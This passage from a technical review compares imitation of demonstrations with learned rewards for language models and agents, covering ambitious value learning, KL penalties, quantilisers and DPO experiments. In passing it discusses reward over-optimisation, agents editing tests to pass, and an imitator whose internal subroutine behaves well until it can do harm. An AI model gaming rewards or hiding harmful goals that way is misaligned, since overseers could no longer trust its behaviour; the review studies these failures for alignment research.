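InversePRM did far better than SFT on the same demonstrations. Compared with outcome rewards, it mainly learned faster. The two were nearly equal after two rounds, and a third round brought the outcome-reward agent to 88.1% success. The test had only about 136 games, so differences of one or two points mean little. InversePRM had 10,000 demonstrations for 3,257 training games, or about three per game. The experiment measured success and did not test whether the agent's trajectories had the same distribution as the demonstrator's.

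Learned rewards for agents can also fail through over-optimisation. In another of Choudhury's experiments, which used a $Q$ function learned from outcomes, the success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while the learned reward kept rising.

Work from 2026 covers parts of the problem. *TrajEvolve* (2026) alternates between training a discriminator and training the policy on ALFWorld and WebShop, but uses the discriminator to assign credit within trajectories rather than to match a demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* includes an experiment with arithmetic tools, but the model writes its list of calls as a single completion, so the experiment involves no random replies. Wu and colleagues leave agents to future work.

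### Rewarding progress along one reference solution

A method can also learn from a demonstration without trying to match the distribution behind it. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, extract a list of intermediate results from one reference solution to each problem. They divide the model's response into segments and reward each segment for the number of new results it reaches:

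$$r_k = \phi(\text{segments } 1 \text{ to } k) - \phi(\text{segments } 1 \text{ to } k-1)$$

Here $\phi$ counts the results reached so far. Reaching a later result also earns credit for the earlier ones that lead to it, and the final answer earns credit for all of them, so a model that finds a shorter route loses no credit. If some policy can always reach the answer, the best policies under this reward are exactly those that always reach it.

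The benefit grows with length. Suppose a problem has 24 steps that must come in order, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 212 attempts, so a reward for the final answer is almost always zero. An average attempt still completes about four steps, which can earn the new reward. Fu, Frans and colleagues prove that, with a reward only at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio of each update shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Under some regularity conditions, with rewards for each turn, the ratio falls no faster than one over the logarithm of the number of steps.

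The test used synthetic mathematics problems of increasing length and a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Probability of the reference solution | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Points reached, one score per response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, scored by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

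Scoring each segment helped most on the longest problems and gave no advantage on the shortest. On a set of real mathematics problems, its accuracy on held-out questions was 45.9%, close to the 44.1% for GRPO and the 46.1% for the reward based on the reference solution's probability. Outside the simplest tasks, the method needs a separate language model to judge which points a response has reached.

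Progressive point matching avoids importance weights and discriminators, and it needs only one demonstration per problem. But it doesn't reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, because two different proofs of the same lemma earn the same reward regardless of how often the demonstrator would have chosen each one.

Fu, Frans and colleagues tested multi-turn tasks, such as a series of number puzzles, but not longer agent tasks such as extended coding. Their reward is based on the assumption that progress is never lost. This is reasonable in mathematics, where a proved lemma remains available, but an agent can lose progress, for example by deleting the right file after finding it.

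## Whether alignment needs a reward or a distribution

Progressive point matching needs a reference solution and a way to recognise progress towards it. Nobody has either for much of what people want from AI systems, such as good advice on running a company. Researchers in *AI alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, have therefore looked to human behaviour. One proposal is to infer a reward that captures what people care about and have a capable system maximise it. Rohin Shah calls this *ambitious value learning* in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*. The alternative is to make the system act as trustworthy people would, without working out what they value.

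### The case for recovering a reward

The argument for ambitious value learning has four premises:

1. People's behaviour reflects stable values.
2. We can model how their behaviour departs from those values.
3. The values still apply in situations that nobody has demonstrated.
4. A system that optimises the values can do better than its demonstrators.

The main attraction of inferring a reward is the chance to do better than the demonstrators. Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, expects many important applications to need better decisions than human experts can make. Shah adds that if safe methods can't exceed human performance, economic incentives will probably lead people to use unsafe ones that can. Sun and van der Schaar note that reinforcement learning has surpassed people at board games, and that AlphaGo used human games to guide its early learning. But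 nobody had to infer AlphaGo's reward from those games, because the rules of Go define winning.

To examine the other premises, Christiano imagines unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this problem far from solved, so more data and faster computers alone wouldn't be enough.

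One possible reason is that stable values don't exist. Christiano thinks cognitive science may well find that the question isn't well defined. If the brain does optimise something, the most likely answer is reproductive success, which isn't what we want a machine to pursue. Shah describes a proposal that doesn't require people to have settled values yet. The system first asks people how they would like to live while they work out what they value, and then learns only from the lives they would prefer. The proposal still assumes that people aren't mistaken about how they want to live in the meantime.

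### Separating values from mistakes

Suppose a system learns from a chess player who sometimes blunders. The most accurate model of the player predicts the blunders too, so a system that follows it will make them. To play better, the system must identify which moves were mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair" and expects it to be as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour. We can't use predictive accuracy to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't identify them from behaviour alone.

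In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans describe how wrong assumptions about a person lead an algorithm to infer the wrong values. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they had full knowledge will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, it may infer that they enjoy resetting it.

In one simulation, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and finishes it on the last day. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or never. After Alice has waited six days, an algorithm that assumes near-optimal behaviour assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. Even after she completes it, the algorithm's estimate of how much she cares is barely higher than its prior estimate. A second algorithm, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never assigns a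 high probability to her not caring.

Long plans make such errors harder to detect. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets two days wrong scores 98%, so choosing the more accurate model means choosing the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to reply that the right model would also predict details, such as what a student chooses to study, but they are not reassured. They point out that in language modelling, simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure, although linguistic theory supported the grammatical models.

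Stuart Russell accepts that the problem is hard. In a reply quoted in the discussion of *IRL in General Environments*, he says machines will have to "invert" actual human behaviour to learn the preferences behind it. He lists understanding real people's preferences and satisfying many people at once as the two main difficulties he and his colleagues are working on.

A commenter there adds that uncertainty about the reward is central to Russell's approach. Shah argues that uncertainty doesn't remove the difficulty, because a system that has learned everything it can will maximise the average of the rewards it still considers possible. That average is a single reward function, and any errors in the assumptions about human mistakes will affect it too. Shah also says most researchers value uncertainty for other reasons and don't expect it to solve this problem.

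Other replies add assumptions. A designer could specify one kind of mistake people make, such as hyperbolic discounting, or learn the mistakes and the reward together under weaker assumptions. Shah is optimistic about requiring that what people say and what they do mostly reflect the same values, with rules for resolving conflicts. Skalse and Abate hold that a completely accurate model of how people's behaviour relates to their values will never be realistic, because building one would require answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

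The objections are weaker for limited tasks. Christiano agrees that inverse reinforcement learning can work for driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. It probably can't work for designing a city.

### Values in new situations

Steinhardt and Evans also give a reason to prefer a reward over a copied policy. People and software have different actions available, so a software agent could never perform most of the actions in videos and history books. But the agent might still get useful information about people's values from those actions.

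The available data makes this difficult. Internet companies have long records of individual users, but only of what they do online. The records might show a student reading course notes every day but not the exam or the internship that made the reading worthwhile. An algorithm could then infer that the student values reading the notes for its own sake, and the error would matter once the student had a better way to prepare. The ambiguity described earlier adds to the problem, since even a perfectly known policy is consistent with many rewards that would lead to different behavior in a changed environment.

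A correct reward might not be enough either. In *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), Alex Turner criticises the strategy of capturing what we want in a loss function, training a system on it, and getting the system to care only about that objective. Turner argues that every step involves a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

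### The case for matching behaviour

Matching the demonstrators' trajectory distribution avoids the need to separate their values from their mistakes. It assumes that the demonstrators behave acceptably, that the system will face situations like those in the demonstrations, and that a close match makes bad outcomes rare.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even very advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. They reply to six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator. One, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that accurate prediction requires choosing where to direct attention, and the subroutine that makes these choices may pursue a goal of its own. If that subroutine behaved well until it had a chance to do harm, the imitator would match the demonstrators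 on every training example, so testing for a match under ordinary conditions can't settle this dispute.

The last premise can be checked with arithmetic. Total variation distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a policy $\pi$ and demonstrator $E$, this means

$$P_\pi(\text{harm}) \le P_E(\text{harm}) + D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_\pi, p_E)$$

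With a distance of 0.01, the policy can do harm in 1% of rollouts even if the demonstrator never does. The table assumes a demonstrator that never does harm. The third column gives the best possible accuracy at telling whether a single rollout came from the policy or the demonstrator, when both are equally likely. The last column gives the number of test rollouts, all harmless, needed for 95% confidence that the policy's rate of harm is no higher than the distance.

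| Distance | Most harmful rollouts per million | Best discriminator's accuracy | Test rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 50.5% | about 300 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 50.005% | about 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 50.00005% | about 3 million |

In the first row, adversarial training has almost nothing left to learn from, yet the policy could still do harm 10,000 times in a million rollouts in the worst case, where the whole mismatch consists of harmful acts. Most of a real mismatch is probably harmless, such as a preference for certain words, but the distance doesn't distinguish harmless differences from harmful ones.

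The forward and reverse KL divergences differ greatly in this case. If the policy does harm 1% of the time and otherwise matches a demonstrator who never does, the forward divergence is $\log(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01 nats. Over a 2,000-token response, that averages 0.000005 nats per token, which would be very hard to detect in the SFT loss. The reverse divergence is infinite, so minimising it exactly would rule out the harm. But nobody can compute it for human demonstrators, and training estimates it from the policy's own samples. If the policy does harm once in a million rollouts, a sample of 10,000 rollouts has a 99% chance of containing no harmful ones.

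The bound also assumes that the system faces the same mix of situations as in training. Suppose 1% of training prompts concern medical emergencies. An average distance of 0.01 would allow the policy to respond harmfully to all of them while matching perfectly on the rest. If emergencies make up 10% of prompts in use, the policy could do harm 10% of the time. There is no bound for situations that never appeared in training, such as having far more power than any demonstrator had.

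*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a stronger guarantee for an imitator that can ask for help. The guarantee covers environments that never reset, where a mistake can be permanent. The imitator keeps every policy that could plausibly be the demonstrator's and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

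Suppose two policies remain plausible, one that takes a harmful action 5% of the time and one that never does. The imitator acts harmlessly 95% of the time and asks for help the other 5%. As long as the demonstrator's true policy is among those it considers, it never takes any action more often than the demonstrator would. The method takes too much computation to implement exactly, and it requires a demonstrator who is available while the system is running.

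### Copied flaws and the limit of the demonstrator's ability

A system that matches its demonstrators perfectly also copies their faults. If people give dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, a matched system that answers a million questions a day gives it 100 times a day. VARL used a discriminator to suppress test editing, but its demonstrations were mostly honest. Designers can remove bad demonstrations before training, but someone has to recognise them. Such filtering amounts to using a reward of 1 for acceptable behaviour and 0 for the rest, so it still depends on human judgement about what is good.

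Training a system to match its demonstrators also gives no reason to expect it to be more capable than they are. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes this objection and suggests training a model to predict people instead. One could then ask the model what people would write under conditions that haven't occurred yet, such as after further scientific progress. Its answers would still be limited to what some conceivable human could produce.

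In practice the limit isn't strict, because a majority vote over a matched policy's samples can correct random mistakes. Suppose the demonstrators and the policy both answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If the policy's errors are independent, the majority of five samples is correct 68% of the time. But voting makes shared mistakes more frequent, so if the demonstrators and the policy are right only 40% of the time, the majority is correct only 32% of the time.

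### Optimising a reward while staying close to people

A designer can also combine the two approaches. Shah mentions *quantilisers*, which rank the actions in some distribution by expected reward and choose at random from the top few per cent. If the distribution is of a person's actions and the cut-off is 10%, the quantiliser is at most ten times as likely as the person to take any given action. If the person would take an action once in a million times, the quantiliser takes it at most once in 100,000, however wrong the reward is.

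Korbak makes a similar point about the KL penalty: the reward only has to be accurate for text close to what people write.

Both methods need the human distribution, but developers have only a model's estimate of it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Russell et al., 2025) proves that using a KL penalty to keep a policy close to a reference policy doesn't reliably prevent bad behaviour if the reference is a Bayesian prediction of what trusted people would do.

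For example, suppose trusted people would never take some action, but the predictor was trained on too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always takes this action has an infinite KL divergence from the people but only $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, from the predictor. When $\beta$ is small, a flawed reward can easily outweigh this penalty, as it did in the test-editing experiment. The researchers propose replacing the predictor with an imitator that asks for help when uncertain.

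### Why checking may be easier to learn than producing

Learning a reward can also help a designer who doesn't need to know anyone's true values. This seems surprising because, as *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out, a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data, and sampling from the policy adds none. Training the policy directly on that data should therefore work at least as well.

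They prove that under ideal conditions the two routes give the same result. Suppose the reward must be the log-probability that some policy gives to a response, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy whose log-probabilities best explain people's comparisons. Reinforcement learning on this reward with an entropy bonus reproduces $\hat\pi$, the policy that direct training would have found. They also prove that a version of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) with a linear loss has the same average update as SFT, because the part of the update that comes from the model's own samples averages to zero.

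Swamy and colleagues' experiments gave a different result. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts from human comparisons, using the DPO loss throughout. The offline version trained on the comparisons directly. The online version first trained a reward model on the same comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's summary to a human one.

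| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Swamy and colleagues tested five explanations, including better regularisation and easier optimisation, and found evidence that none was sufficient. They favour a sixth, that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In standard theory, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Choosing among a billion policies therefore takes about three times as many examples as choosing among a thousand judging rules. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple judging rule.

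The reward model and the policy were networks of the same size, so this count doesn't apply to them directly. Swamy and colleagues rely instead on the observation that large networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. They support this with the finding that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

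If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports two tests of this prediction. For two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other test, the reward was the word overlap with a human summary that the model never saw, so judging exactly would require knowing that summary. Online training left the score almost unchanged, at 0.352 compared with 0.354 without it.

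Both results fit the prediction, but they could have other explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind, and a reward model that can't see the human summary may be too inaccurate to help. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against the explanation behind the prediction.

They expect the advantage to be larger for agentic tasks and others that require long-range planning, but they didn't test this. Their experiments used comparisons, although they argue the same reasoning applies to demonstrations and cite Choudhury's work on agents as further evidence. InversePRM outperformed SFT on the same demonstrations, but its agent also practised in the game, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of learning a reward.
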